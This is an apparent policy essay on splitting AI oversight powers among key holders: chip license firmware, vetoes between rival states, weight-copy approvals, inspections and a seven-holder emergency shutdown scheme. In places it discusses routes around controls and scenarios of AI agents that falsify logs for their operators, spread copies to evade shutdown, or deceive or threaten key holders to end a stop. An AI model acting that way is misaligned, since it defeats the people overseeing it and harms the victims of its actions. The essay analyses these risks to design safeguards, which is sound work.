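Petrie and Aarne expect the quickest route to be new firmware that makes existing chips check for a license, though they expect this to be easier to defeat than a hardware change. These chips accept firmware with only the manufacturer's signature, so the manufacturer could issue a later version that skips the license check, and a government could order it to. For control to be shared, the quorum would also have to control firmware updates.

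Outside engineers could also fit a guarantee processor to existing machines, most likely by replacing the network card that connects each chip to the others. An early prototype monitors a chip's power consumption. Petrie and Aarne outline a project costing $10 million to $100 million that could lead to deployment in two to four years if everything fitted together easily.

Lawmakers have focused on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, called for exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, but did not call for a license from a group of key holders. A chip can estimate its location by timing how long a trusted server takes to reply. Petrie and colleagues warn that if the chip also locks itself when it gets no reply, whoever runs the server can shut it down by not answering. Letting chips use servers run by several states would reduce that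 danger.

### The chips already in use

These mechanisms would only work on chips that have them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to build the hardware into all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started now, the transition would be complete between 2030 and 2034. AI tools may speed up the design work, but factories would still have to make the new chips and data centers would still have to replace the old ones.

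The second part of that estimate depends on rapid growth in computing power. According to the research group Epoch AI, whose figures Petrie and Aarne use, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had the mechanism, chips without it would provide 44% of the total after one year and 8% after three. If growth slowed, their share would fall more slowly.

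Even 8% would be a lot, because the total would have grown twelvefold by then. Unless owners had scrapped some of the old chips, there would be as many as on the first day. Those chips could also do more, since training a model to a given standard takes less computation each year, as Sastry and colleagues observe. Governments would need to register the old chips, buy them back or watch the buildings that house them. Otherwise, a dangerous project that key holders refused to license might move to older hardware.

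### What chipmakers object to

Manufacturers would have to do much of the work, and Nvidia, the most important one, is opposed. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post that kill switches and back doors in chips would give hackers and hostile states something to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning.

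Splitting the keys answers part of this objection. A thief who stole one key could not switch anything off, and a published design would not be a secret back door. But a quorum doesn't help if the circuit that checks the signatures is flawed. Petrie acknowledges that a faulty security block could stop a customer's chip for no reason, and that adding thousands of these blocks could complicate the layout. He expects ordinary testing to catch such faults, as it does for the many other components chipmakers buy from outside suppliers. He may be right about accidental faults, but Nvidia's worry about deliberate attacks is harder to dismiss, particularly since Sastry and colleagues warn that an AI system beyond human control might itself use a remote shutdown mechanism to disable computers.

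Cost is also an obstacle to adoption. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would normally tolerate an increase of 1% or 2%, perhaps 5% if regulations required it, and as much as 20% with support from the highest levels. A company that added the mechanism voluntarily would be charging more for a chip that other people could turn off, while its competitors sold chips without the mechanism. Chipmakers are therefore unlikely to add it until a law or a very large buyer requires all of them to do so.

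## Would rival states accept shared keys?

Rival states might share control over the rules in AI chips if each could be confident that the others would not turn that control against it. Aarne and Petrie compare two ways of sharing it. Requiring every approver to sign a rule change gives each one a veto, while requiring only a supermajority lets a coalition impose rules on a state that objects.

### Everyone signs, or most do

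Suppose three states start with no limit on the size of AI training runs. The first wants to cap them at 10^25 operations, the second at 10^26 and the third at 10^27. If all three must sign, the cap will be 10^27, because the third state will refuse anything lower. The state most willing to take risks therefore sets the limit for everyone. Aarne and Petrie note that a larger group is more likely to include a very risk-tolerant state. A larger group also takes longer to reach agreement.

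But the outcome depends on the initial rules. If the chips came with a cap of 10^24, all three states would sign an increase to 10^25, and then the most cautious one would block anything higher. Because any later change would need unanimous consent, rivals would probably fight hardest over the first version.

Under a 2-of-3 rule, two states could impose a cap of 10^26 on the third. They could also use the rules to pressure it, perhaps into sharing its technology. Aarne and Petrie see no clear way to guarantee neutral rules, so they expect every major state to demand a veto.

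International organisations offer some precedents. *lit review of some international organisations*, a forum post, reports that the International Seabed Authority, set up to prevent conflict over deep-sea mining, failed to win United States support without weighted voting. ITER, a fusion energy project whose members include the United States, China and Russia, has weighted votes but requires unanimity on many issues. Rivals can evidently run a technical project together on those terms, though a fusion reactor threatens their security much less than advanced AI might.

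Smaller states have less leverage, and giving each a veto would make agreement nearly impossible. Aarne and Petrie suggest these states could act together as one approver. If 30 small states shared a seat and decided by majority, it would take 15 of them to withhold its signature.

A supermajority rule might still appeal to states that can't predict who will be outvoted, but the United States and China can guess fairly well. A baseline ruleset, the short list of things a chip may always do, would limit what a state loses when it is outvoted. Even so, Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely.

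### Refusing to renew

Because each version of the rules expires, an approver can also threaten to let everyone's chips lock by refusing to sign the next one. If all approvers must sign, one refusal is enough. The refusing state's own chips would lock too, so the threat is more believable from a state that has few AI chips or depends little on them. It is most believable from a state that has secretly found a way to free its own chips from the rules, because refusing would do that state almost no harm and could lock all its rivals' chips.

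Letting any one approver extend the current rules would remove the threat of a worldwide shutdown, but it would also make secret extensions possible. A state whose chips had escaped the rules through a flaw could still veto the update that would fix it. Requiring a majority for extensions would stop one approver from secretly extending the rules alone, but two of three approvers could then withhold extensions to force concessions from the third. Technical checks on which rules a chip is running help only if inspectors know the chip exists.

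Aarne and Petrie also consider keeping the veto but making it less destructive. The expiring rules could apply only to chips used for AI research, while chips that run finished models would fall back on the baseline ruleset. A refusal would then stop the development of new models but leave hospitals and businesses with the ones they already use. States that had fallen behind could use the veto to bargain for slower development, stricter safety rules or a share of the benefits.

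Rivals would probably find this version easiest to accept, because a failed negotiation would not shut down their economies. However, it requires chips that can distinguish research from ordinary use, and Aarne and Petrie think a baseline ruleset would be very hard to build into early versions of the technology.

### Who builds the lock?

States would also have to trust the device that counts their signatures. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design it together and justify every choice to one another, which would make a back door hard to hide. If they could not cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock whenever the two disagreed. The blocs could also put one tamper-proof enclosure inside another.

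Another option is for each bloc to build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want its rival's enclosures to be hard to open. The same swap would not work for the processor, because the bloc that made it could hide a flaw in the license check and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

Inspectors from each bloc would watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they sampled one in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 doctored devices, but only about a 10% chance if there were 100. That might deter a state from building a secret data center, which would take many chips. Sampling would offer much less protection against theft, since a single compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model.

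### Is cheating worth it?

To see whether an agreement would last, Aarne and Petrie model two blocs that can either keep it or secretly break it and race for dominance in AI. Once one bloc's cheating comes to light, the other races too. A bloc values the agreement at 1, and both losing the race and a catastrophe at 0. The first to cheat can expect

W × (1 - c) × p,

where W is the value of winning, c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the cheater's chance of winning if it does not. Cheating pays if the result is more than 1.

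Aarne and Petrie conclude that both blocs would keep the agreement. They assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the agreement, that the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%, and that the first to cheat wins at most 75% of the time. (Their main text has "at least" 1.5, but the argument only works with the "at most" in their appendix.) But at exactly those limits, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 ≈ 1.01 times as much as the agreement, so a bloc would gain slightly by cheating. With the other two values at their limits, the agreement holds only if the cheater's chance of winning is below 74%.

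| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Cheating pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

The result depends heavily on the value of winning. If that value rises from 1.5 to 2, a modest head start is enough to make cheating worthwhile. Above about 2.2, each bloc would rather race even with only a 50% chance of winning.

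Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise for the value of winning. A state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size would value winning at between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would value it at near 1. Their optimism therefore depends on a guess about how much national leaders want to dominate, and one ambitious leader is enough to break the agreement.

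The 10% chance of catastrophe comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. An uncontrolled race would presumably be more dangerous than that and could also lead to a war between great powers. But a leader deciding whether to cheat would act on their own estimate, which might be much lower than the researchers'.

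The model also assigns defeat by a rival the same value as extinction, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is unrealistic. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold above which cheating would be advantageous would fall from 74% to 68%.

The same arithmetic applies to the decision to join. A bloc with an 80% chance of winning would value the race at 1.08, slightly more than an equal agreement. Its rival, with a 20% chance, would value the race at only 0.27. The weaker bloc could therefore make large concessions and still do better than by racing, while the stronger bloc would need only slightly better than equal terms to join.

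### Checking instead of controlling

The blocs could also agree to verification without sharing control of the rules. Chips would prove what their owners had used them for, but would not block any use. A state could break the agreement at any time, and the others would respond by retaliating or abandoning it too.

Aarne and Petrie think verification may be more stable than shared rules, even though it seems weaker. Under verification, a state that caught its rival cheating could immediately use its own chips however it wanted. Under shared rules, it would first have to find a way around the restrictions on its chips, while the cheater built up a lead. If the first state to cheat had a 60% chance of winning under verification and an 80% chance under shared rules, cheating would be worth 0.81 under verification and 1.08 under shared rules, with the other assumptions unchanged. Those two percentages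 are invented, but they illustrate how stronger restrictions could make cheating more attractive.

Shared rules make it harder to start cheating. A state that had to tamper with chips one at a time would free them slowly, and others might notice. The worst case is a software flaw that lets it free a huge number at once.

Verification has a different weakness, which is that if the agreement collapsed, both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips they could immediately use for whatever they had agreed not to do. Shared rules would be safer if a state could gain a decisive advantage by cheating for just a few hours. Aarne and Petrie considered such a quick advantage implausible in April 2025, but it becomes more plausible as AI gets better at AI research.

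The case for rival states sharing keys to the rules is weaker than it first appears. Keys could still have a smaller role alongside verification, such as withholding operating licenses from chips that a government claims to have lost.

### Two vetoes or 52% of the votes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would give the United States and China a veto each. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those above 10^22. An executive council, initially made up of those two countries, would set policy by consensus. Either country could also veto decisions by the technical body running the system day to day.

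Here the starting rule is a strict ban, so a deadlock would keep it in place, and the more cautious government could block any loosening. But the ban would also need tightening, because the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by about two-thirds each year, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. To stay equally strict, the limit would have to drop to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. The treaty would also restrict research to slow this trend. The technical body's head could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. As in Bosnia, a refusal to act would help whoever was already causing the danger.

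The council would also approve challenge inspections, which one country can demand of another. If approval requires consensus, like the council's other decisions, either government could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft supports separate intelligence gathering by both countries, so neither would have to rely on the council alone.

A similar draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gives no great power a veto. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most matters by majority. The council needs only ten members present to vote, so six could tighten the training limit even if the United States and China both objected. It seems very unlikely that either country would accept that.

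In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes that allies share control of a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

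The second condition, that five other founders agree, could be all that stops the United States from making major decisions alone. Shares in the project carry votes unless companies own them, and the plan sets aside 23% of the shares for later buyers, including companies. If companies bought all of these, or nobody had bought them yet, the United States could hold 52 of every 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds. Forethought leaves the second condition out of its draft treaty text.

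The plan also includes something close to shared keys. The founding countries would each hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. The leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches in the project's data centers, as protection against an American takeover. If each leader could use a switch alone, any one country could stop the project.

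The voting rules come from Intelsat, an organization that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States began with about 60% of the votes, but important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. A new agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

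Intelsat is encouraging evidence that a dominant country will accept limits from its allies when it wants their cooperation. It is much weaker evidence about rivals. The Soviet Union launched a competing system in 1971 that stayed small and did Intelsat little harm, but even a small competing AGI project could be dangerous. Forethought would encourage China to join, but not as a founder, because it assumes the United States would refuse to accept China in that role. China would have no veto and would have to trust a project in which its main rival held most of the votes.

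### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but had not agreed to share control of it. After a September summit in Washington, they announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

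Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work.

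These commitments give neither country a veto over the other's AI, and the announced terms do not require either government to consult the other before acting. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips, which gives China another reason to build its own. Having its own chips would make it easier for China to leave any later agreement on shared chip rules.

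Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they propose working toward the treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The dialogue and the incident channel could be part of that first stage. But the channel depends on each government choosing to report its own incidents, so neither side can reliably use it to detect cheating by the other.

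## Which AI oversight powers can be split, and which cannot?

Key holders can share the power to update an AI chip much more easily than the power to inspect a laboratory. An update takes effect when the chip checks their signatures, but an inspection can take weeks of reading files and asking questions, and signatures at the start don't control what the inspector does with the answers.

The five tests below help to tell such powers apart. They are a synthesis of the cases in earlier sections, not an established standard.

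1. Officials use the power in a distinct act, such as issuing an order.
2. Equipment refuses to carry out the act without a quorum.
3. No other route gives the same result.
4. Key holders can check what they are approving.
5. The decision can wait for them.

Most of these tests come from failures. ICANN's staff can drill open the boxes that its outside key holders lock. Soviet generals may have been able to launch missiles without any of the three briefcases. Bybit's signers approved a transaction they couldn't read. The UN approved air support for Srebrenica hours after the Dutch battalion expected it.

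Companies and officials may both try to bypass multi-party authorization. A company might train its model on old chips that don't check for a license, and an official who can't get enough signatures might use a different law, such as the export controls that Commerce Secretary Lutnick used in June.

The security the equipment needs depends on who wants to get around it. A company would want to ignore a shutdown order with too few signatures, so if the law made such orders void, ordinary software on its servers could check the signatures. But a company that wants to train without a license has a reason to attack the check, so stopping it would require tamper-resistant chips. Even then, Ansari argues that the hardware should be designed to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections are, because no chip can be completely tamper-proof.

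The table grades each power roughly, as of December 2026.

| Power | Distinct act | Equipment can refuse | No other route | Holders can check | Can wait | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing a training run | Yes | Not yet | Partly | Partly | Yes | Keys, once chips can enforce them |
| Approving or revoking a deployment | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Usually | Keys backed by a statute |
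| Changing chip rules | Yes | Not yet | Partly | Yes | Usually | Keys, once the chips exist |
| Releasing or copying weights | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Keys now |
| Emergency shutdown | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Barely | Few keys and a short time limit |
| Restart | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | More keys than a shutdown |
| Inspection and data access | Partly | Rarely | No | Rarely | Sometimes | Courts, logs and publicity |
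| Writing rules and appointing officials | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Legislatures, courts and publicity |

### Training runs, releases and chip rules

Licensing a training run is a distinct decision that can usually wait a few weeks, but enforcing the license is difficult. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) reports no technological hurdle to restricting AI work at the data-center level, but rates restrictions built into chips as low in readiness. For now, a data center could refuse to start a large job without three valid signatures, but that would do little good if the developer owned the data center.

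The key holders would also have trouble checking the application. Ansari observes that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies to report their own computation use. Software can help. One set of classifiers recognized AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested such software against developers who disguise their work.

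Approval of a finished model is easier to split because testers can examine the model first. If three of five key holders had to sign each release, and the company's servers loaded only versions with those signatures, no single official could block a model over a grudge or approve a dangerous one as a favor. But the rule would bind officials only if Congress also barred them from pulling models by other means, including export-control letters.

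Revoking an approval needs more care, since hospitals and businesses may already depend on the model. Four signatures and a week's notice would be reasonable if a separate power covered emergencies. If the company has published the weights, it is too late to revoke the approval.

In theory, the power to update the rules on AI chips fits the tests best. Using it means signing an update, key holders can have experts read the update before they sign, and most updates can wait. But chips that enforce such rules don't exist yet, and the key holders would also have to control firmware updates.

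### Who guards the weights now?

Control over copying model weights is the easiest of these powers for organizations to split today. Copying a file is a distinct act, ordinary computers can block it, and it is rarely urgent.

Anthropic described its own version of two-party authorization in a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 security measures. An employee who needs access to the model weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic's announcement of the measures presents two-party authorization as an established practice at security-conscious organizations. The company's February 2026 risk report still lists the rule and also applies it to other sensitive resources.

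This protects against a thief who takes over one employee's account. It gives much less protection against the people who normally handle the weights. The risk report excludes nation-state attackers with advanced capabilities and "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the measures are meant to stop. It defines sophisticated insiders as those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. Many of the employees who use the two-party system seem to fit that definition.

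Both employees also work for the same CEO, so, like the two officers in a missile crew, they can restrain each other better than they can restrain the person at the top. Anthropic seems to recognize the problem. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the company recommends that AI developers protect their weights against insiders, including the CEO. The most obvious way to protect them from the CEO would be to require approval from someone outside the company.

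Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that contain the weights. The weights of a large model take up several terabytes. At ten megabytes a second, for example, a thief would need about 2.3 days to copy two terabytes, and at one megabyte a second about 23 days. The limit backs up the two-party rule by giving the company time to notice a theft.

Other organizations' computers offer another route, because Anthropic's models also run on cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, which would include teams at those three companies. Anthropic requires its hosting partners to have equivalent controls, including approval for access to deployed models and review of code by more than one person. But an outside key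 holder at Anthropic couldn't verify what a cloud company's administrators were doing.

Guarding the weights also does not prevent people from misusing the model. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's service and used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One of those models was Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Nobody took any weights, so even a perfect rule for copying them would not have prevented this misuse.

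RAND (2024), a US research organization, interviewed 32 experts for a report on securing model weights. It urged developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, run programs to catch disloyal insiders, and encrypt the weights even while the model is running. For the longer term, it suggested hardware that answers requests to the model without giving out the weights, much as a hardware security module signs without giving out its key. It warned that developers could not yet protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop.

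Key holders can approve a copy of the model weights without having access to them, so adding key holders doesn't require giving more people access. An outside auditor could sign a request that names the file, its destination and its purpose without being able to open the file. If the rule requires both the company and the auditor to sign, the auditor can block a copy but can't take one. The same arrangement would let a government veto a transfer without receiving the model.

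Publishing the weights should require the most signatures, because nobody can reverse it. Requiring signatures from five of seven key holders and a one-month wait would add little time compared with what a developer spends on training.

Some routes would remain open. RAND lists bribery, extortion and armed break-ins. It also notes that a spy can pose as anyone, so an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help a foreign state while believing that he was helping to slow it down. A rival could also train a similar model if it learned the developer's methods, which cannot be locked away in a single file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) says this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can pass to a rival in a brief conversation.

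### Inspectors, rules and appointments

A government inspector has to enter a laboratory, read its records and question its staff. Key holders could approve the visit, but they can't know in advance what the inspector will find or decide to copy. An official looking for a company's secrets could submit an honest-looking request and collect them during the visit.

Requiring officials to sign off before access is granted is even less useful when the access is long-term. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for a legal requirement that AI companies host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. An evaluator might open hundreds of files a week, and if five officials had to approve each one, they would soon either stop reading the requests or stall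 the evaluation.

A veto over inspections would also help companies with something to hide. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three key holders friendly to a company could keep inspectors out indefinitely. An official who couldn't get a quorum might still use a subpoena, an informant or a spy.

Courts are better suited to checking inspections. A judge can limit a search to particular records, hear the company's objections, and exclude or return material that inspectors took improperly. The judge could also review logs of every file inspectors open, and a public report would let other people assess whether inspections fell mostly on the government's critics. These checks all work during or after the inspection, when people know what happened.

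Part of the inspector's power can still require more than one party's approval. Users' private conversations could stay encrypted unless a court and an independent privacy office both approved decrypting a named account. Decrypting an account is a distinct act, so the two approvers would have something specific to check. Joint approval would not help with the inspector's other work, such as deciding whether a company's safety tests were any good.

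The power to write rules is even harder to split with keys. Long before there is a final text to sign, officials choose which experts to consult, which risks to measure and what words like "dangerous" mean. They can also change a rule's effect later by interpreting it differently or not enforcing it. Key holders could refuse to sign the final text, but if they started rewriting it, they would be acting as an unelected legislature.

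The same goes for appointing key holders. If the current key holders had to approve every new one, a faction that won a majority under a 3-of-5 rule could choose its own successors for decades. A president who appointed them all might control their signatures. Staggered terms, confirmation by a legislature and court review of dismissals limit both dangers, and all three depend on people outside the group.

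After a legislature lawfully replaces a key holder, chips or servers can require a quorum's signatures before accepting the new public key. This stops a clerk from secretly adding a key, but it doesn't ensure that the legislature chose well. The law must also provide a way to replace holders who refuse to sign for their successors.

### What a shutdown order has to reach

An AI service depends on software, chips, networks and electricity, and different companies often control them. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes each of these as a level at which someone could stop a dangerous system. Each level has one or more "intervention owners" with the technical ability to stop the system. The owner may not be the company that developed the model.

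An owner can usually act narrowly or broadly. A network owner could temporarily block one internet address or cut off many at once, and a data center owner could disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broad stops cause more collateral damage because other customers' work runs on the same equipment. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organizations need a plan for it.

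According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft can already halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs to keep working.

The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider can block their account or address. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, several owners may have to act together. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that before ordering a stop, officials find out where the incident is coming from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention, and how to verify that it worked.

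*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) arranges the options in the United States as a sequence of steps, ending with the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Who controls it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Voluntarily cut network access and cancel credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
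| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' computers |
| Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has lost control |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Network carriers, internet exchanges, data center landlord | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or it moves to computers abroad |

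Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut power to data centers fast enough today. If the companies wouldn't act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Even cutting the power might not work, since backup supplies kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

Stopping a system in one place is much easier than stopping it everywhere. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer told Hall that a local switch was probably trivial to make, since "you literally unplug a cable", but that a global one was almost impossible. Colgan and colleagues likewise exclude agents that can move to other computers faster than people can find them.

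They also complain that current proposals focus on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. Shared keys are open to the same criticism, because seven officials could all sign an order within a minute without knowing which building to send it to.

### Two to stop, five to continue

A short emergency stop can have a lower threshold than a long one. For illustration, suppose seven people hold keys. Any two can stop a model for 72 hours. The stop then lapses unless five agree to extend it, by up to 14 days at a time. Any four can end it early.

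The table uses the same invented odds as before, with each holder having an independent 10% chance of being under someone else's control.

| Act | Signatures needed | Refusals that block it | Chance that captured holders could do it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a model for 72 hours | 2 | 6 | 15% |
| End a stop early | 4 | 4 | 0.27% |
| Extend a stop | 5 | 3 | 0.02% |

A 15% chance of misuse is worse than the 10% chance with a single official. But captured holders who start a stop can keep a model off for only three days, while an official acting alone under the AI Kill Switch Act could issue an order with no expiry date. Extending the stop beyond three days would take five captured holders, which at these odds happens about once in 5,700 cases.

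Conversely, three captured holders could let a dangerous model restart by refusing to extend the stop. If the other holders were all available and willing to sign, a justified stop would lapse 2.6% of the time. Requiring only four signatures for an extension would cut this to about 0.3%, but would raise the chance of a wrongful extension from 0.02% to 0.27%. The choice depends on whether the designers worry more about a dangerous model restarting or about holders wrongly keeping a model off.

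Two holders could also get around the time limit by ordering a new stop every three days. To prevent this, each holder could be limited to starting one stop of a given model in any 30 days. Two captured holders could then keep the model off for only 72 hours in that period. Seven holders make at most three separate pairs, so even if all of them took part, they could keep it off for only nine days without the five signatures needed for an extension.

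No institution should be able to start a stop alone either. Each should appoint at most two of the seven, and the two who start a stop should have to come from different institutions. An agency that controls both of its appointees would then still need someone from another institution to start a stop, and would need one more refusal to block an extension. Enforcing these rules requires separate signatures, because a single threshold signature would hide who signed.

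The two-signature stop should also be narrow. It could cover only one model or agent. Shutting down a data center that serves other customers would then require four signatures. Otherwise the order that needs the fewest signatures would also do the most collateral damage.

For the near future, software on companies' servers would have to check most of these signatures. A company that wanted to disobey could alter the software, so the law would need penalties for ignoring a valid order.

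### A real emergency

Colgan and colleagues give an example of an emergency in which cutting the power might seem attractive. A mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data center space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original model's developer has no control over the adapted version.

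Once a victim traced the attacks to the data center, two key holders could order the center's operator to disconnect the agent's servers. They would need to know only that the evidence justified three days without the agent. The other holders could then examine the victims' records, since the firm's own logs would be unreliable, and decide whether to extend the disconnection.

The order should apply to the agent wherever it runs. If investigators find a second copy the next day, they shouldn't need another pair of holders to stop it. They would have to notify all seven holders of each new location, so that nobody could use an order against one agent to shut down unrelated systems.

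Whether there would be time to find two holders depends on how early a warning comes. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, there might have been plenty of time. OpenAI told Axios that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models got in. Other warnings may come much later or not at all. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

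A company can stop its own service without waiting for any key holder, because it isn't using the state's power against anyone. OpenAI's staff must pause suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, and the company wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases. The government quorum is for cases like the firm with false logs, where the responsible company can't or won't act.

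A capable AI system might also try to deceive or threaten the key holders, as Colgan and colleagues warn. It would have to neutralize six of the seven holders to prevent the first stop, but only three to end the stop after 72 hours, so the deadline is the weak point of the design. Trained deputies, named in advance by the institution that appointed each holder, would help if the system cut off a holder's communications, but not if it had convinced three holders that the danger was over.

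### A false alarm

Suppose a stop requires approval from any two of seven key holders, and an AI monitor wrongly flags an authorized security test as an attack. The chance of a wrongful stop depends on how many holders receive the alarm. If each holder who receives it has an independent 10% chance of believing it, the chance of a wrongful stop is 1% when only the two on duty are alerted and 15% when all seven are.

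Calling only two holders, though, raises the risk that they fail to recognize a real attack. If each holder independently recognizes one 90% of the time, both people on duty would do so only 81% of the time. With all seven on the call, at least two would almost certainly recognize it. In practice, the holders would not be independent, because the same faulty monitor could mislead all of them. At least one of the two signers should therefore speak to the company or a victim before signing, even if it takes a few minutes.

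After a mistaken stop, four holders could restore the service as soon as they had seen the evidence, perhaps by the next morning. If they couldn't be reached, customers might be without it for three days. An outage that long would be serious for a hospital, which is a good reason to keep the first stop narrow and let hospitals switch to another approved model.

The time limit might also make people more willing to act. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research center at Berkeley, told Hall that people might have to decide on a shutdown before they had all the information. Vermeer thought people with a shutdown switch would have little incentive to use it, because shutting a system down is expensive. Two officials may find it easier to sign a three-day order than one that could close a company.

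### A politically motivated stop

In June, the controls that Lutnick imposed on a Friday evening lasted 18 days. Under the seven-holder rule, he would have needed a second signature from another institution to impose them, and the three-day limit would have ended them on Monday evening unless five holders had agreed to continue. The holders might have agreed, since the jailbreak had alarmed the administration, but they would have had to examine the evidence that Anthropic disputed.

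The design is much weaker against an official who needs only a three-day stop. A president who wanted to silence a campaign's AI service could have two loyal holders stop it on the Saturday before an election. The stop would lapse on Tuesday, after many people had voted. Four other holders could reverse it sooner, but only if they could meet over the weekend and were willing to defy the president.

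Publishing the signers' names and reasons within hours would make signing politically riskier. Congress could also require four signatures for stops in the last week before an election. That would protect campaigns, but it would make that week a better time for a real attacker to strike. A narrower rule might require four signatures only to stop services that parties or candidates use in their campaigns.

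A statute would also have to make the seven-holder rule the only way for the government to order an AI shutdown.

### Who gets it back first?

Restarting a model can normally wait for a careful check, so it should take more signatures than stopping it. Requiring four of seven is enough to prevent two holders from restarting a model that another two have just stopped. If five holders had voted for an extension, the four signatures would also have to include at least two of those five, who would presumably want to know what had changed.

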